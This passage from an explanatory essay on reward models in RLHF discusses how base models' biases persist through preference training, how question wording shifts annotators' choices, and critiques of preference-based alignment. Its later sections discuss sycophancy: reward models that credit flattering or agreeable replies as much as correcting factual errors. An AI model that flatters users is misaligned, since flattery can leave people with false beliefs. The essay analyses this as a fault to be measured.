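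Christian and colleagues conclude that preference training can't readily overcome these biases. Their runs support a milder claim, since enough ordinary preference data mostly removed this difference. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although their developers used a method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may preserve its biases too. In their own runs, the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory, and full training might change more.

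Both reward models learned from the same choices, so those choices can't explain why one favours "Freedom" and the other "Love". That doesn't make either answer wrong. Annotators probably saw few questions like this one, so the training data provide no standard for judging the answers. Analysts who find an unexpected value can check where it came from by testing the same attribute in the base model's probabilities, or by training two different base models on the same preference data.

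### How the question affects the choice

Even when pairs are carefully controlled, annotators' choices depend on what they think they are being asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simple game, where every participant could be taught the same reward. A vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants compared two short stretches of driving.

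There are at least two sensible ways to compare stretches of driving. One is to add up the points earned in each, and the other is to measure regret, which is how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available ones. The two can rank stretches differently. A driver who collects coins while moving away from the goal may earn more points than one who heads straight for it but hasn't arrived when the stretch ends, even though the first driver made worse decisions. A reward model trained on the assumption that people compare total points will misinterpret the choices of people who compare regret.

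The researchers asked one group which path they preferred, another which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third which path reflected better decision-making. Asking about outcomes made the choices fit the points model better (p < 0.05), though the effect was small. Asking about decision-making moved choices towards the regret model, but not significantly. Each group had only nine people, and the test appears to have compared individual choices instead of people, which would overstate the certainty because one person's choices tend to be alike.

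A second version of the game included tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. Neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one of them significantly moved people towards a model it wasn't meant to favour. Stronger interventions, such as showing people each path's points or regret or training them to calculate it, produced clear shifts in the same game (p < 0.01).

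For a single chatbot response, these models of choice make nearly the same predictions, so the result doesn't apply directly, but the general concern does. The instructions also made a difference in Mannering and colleagues' study of attractive faces. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train a system. They recommend treating preference labels as survey answers, which depend on the wording of the question as well as the person. An analyst who reports that a reward model departs from human preferences should therefore also report the question people answered.

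### Are choices the right standard?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a deeper objection to much of the field, which it calls "preferentist". It argues against treating preferences as what human values consist of, as the main evidence about those values, or as what an AI system ought to satisfy. It points to known difficulties, including combining different people's preferences, dealing with anti-social or changing ones, and inferring preferences from behaviour at all.

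Several results support parts of this objection. Pooling the judgments of experts and lay readers produced a value that suited neither group. Few developers would want a reward model to learn LMArena visitors' dislike of appropriate refusals. If people's answers change with the wording while the underlying reward stays fixed, their choices can't directly show what they value.

A defender of preferences could reply that these are reasons to collect better choices. The training data suggested that people like jargon slightly, and another set of choices, between responses that differed in little besides jargon, corrected that impression. Choices made with longer deliberation, fact-checking and more representative annotators might correct other mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* acknowledges that proponents of the preference-based approach have themselves pointed out many of its difficulties.

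Another reply is that the alternatives also rest on somebody's judgement. If developers replace annotators' choices with written principles, such as honesty and respect for the user, someone still has to decide what a response should do when the principles conflict. That decision sets an exchange rate between them, as a preference dataset does. If the developers make it alone, their tastes replace those of thousands of annotators, and users may reasonably object.

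These replies work well for jargon but less well for sycophancy. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, people chose the agreeable version about half the time, so a reward model that does the same passes the test. Someone who still considers this a fault needs a reason other than people's choices, such as that flattery can leave users with false beliefs. The defender can answer that people also prefer to have true beliefs, and on reflection would put this ahead of a pleasant reply. The two sides then disagree about whether that judgment has authority because people would reach it on reflection or because the reasons for it are good. If its authority comes from the reasons, preferences are evidence about what matters but don't settle it.

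An analyst can measure implicit values without resolving this, and can make the reflective standard more practical by showing people what a reward model has learned. Someone who compares two answers never sees how thousands of such comparisons together trade one quality against another. If a reward model gives a flattering opening as much credit as correcting a factual error, the analyst can tell annotators so, show them examples, and ask whether a chatbot should learn from that score. Their answers would also depend on the wording of the question, so it would be worth asking in more than one way.
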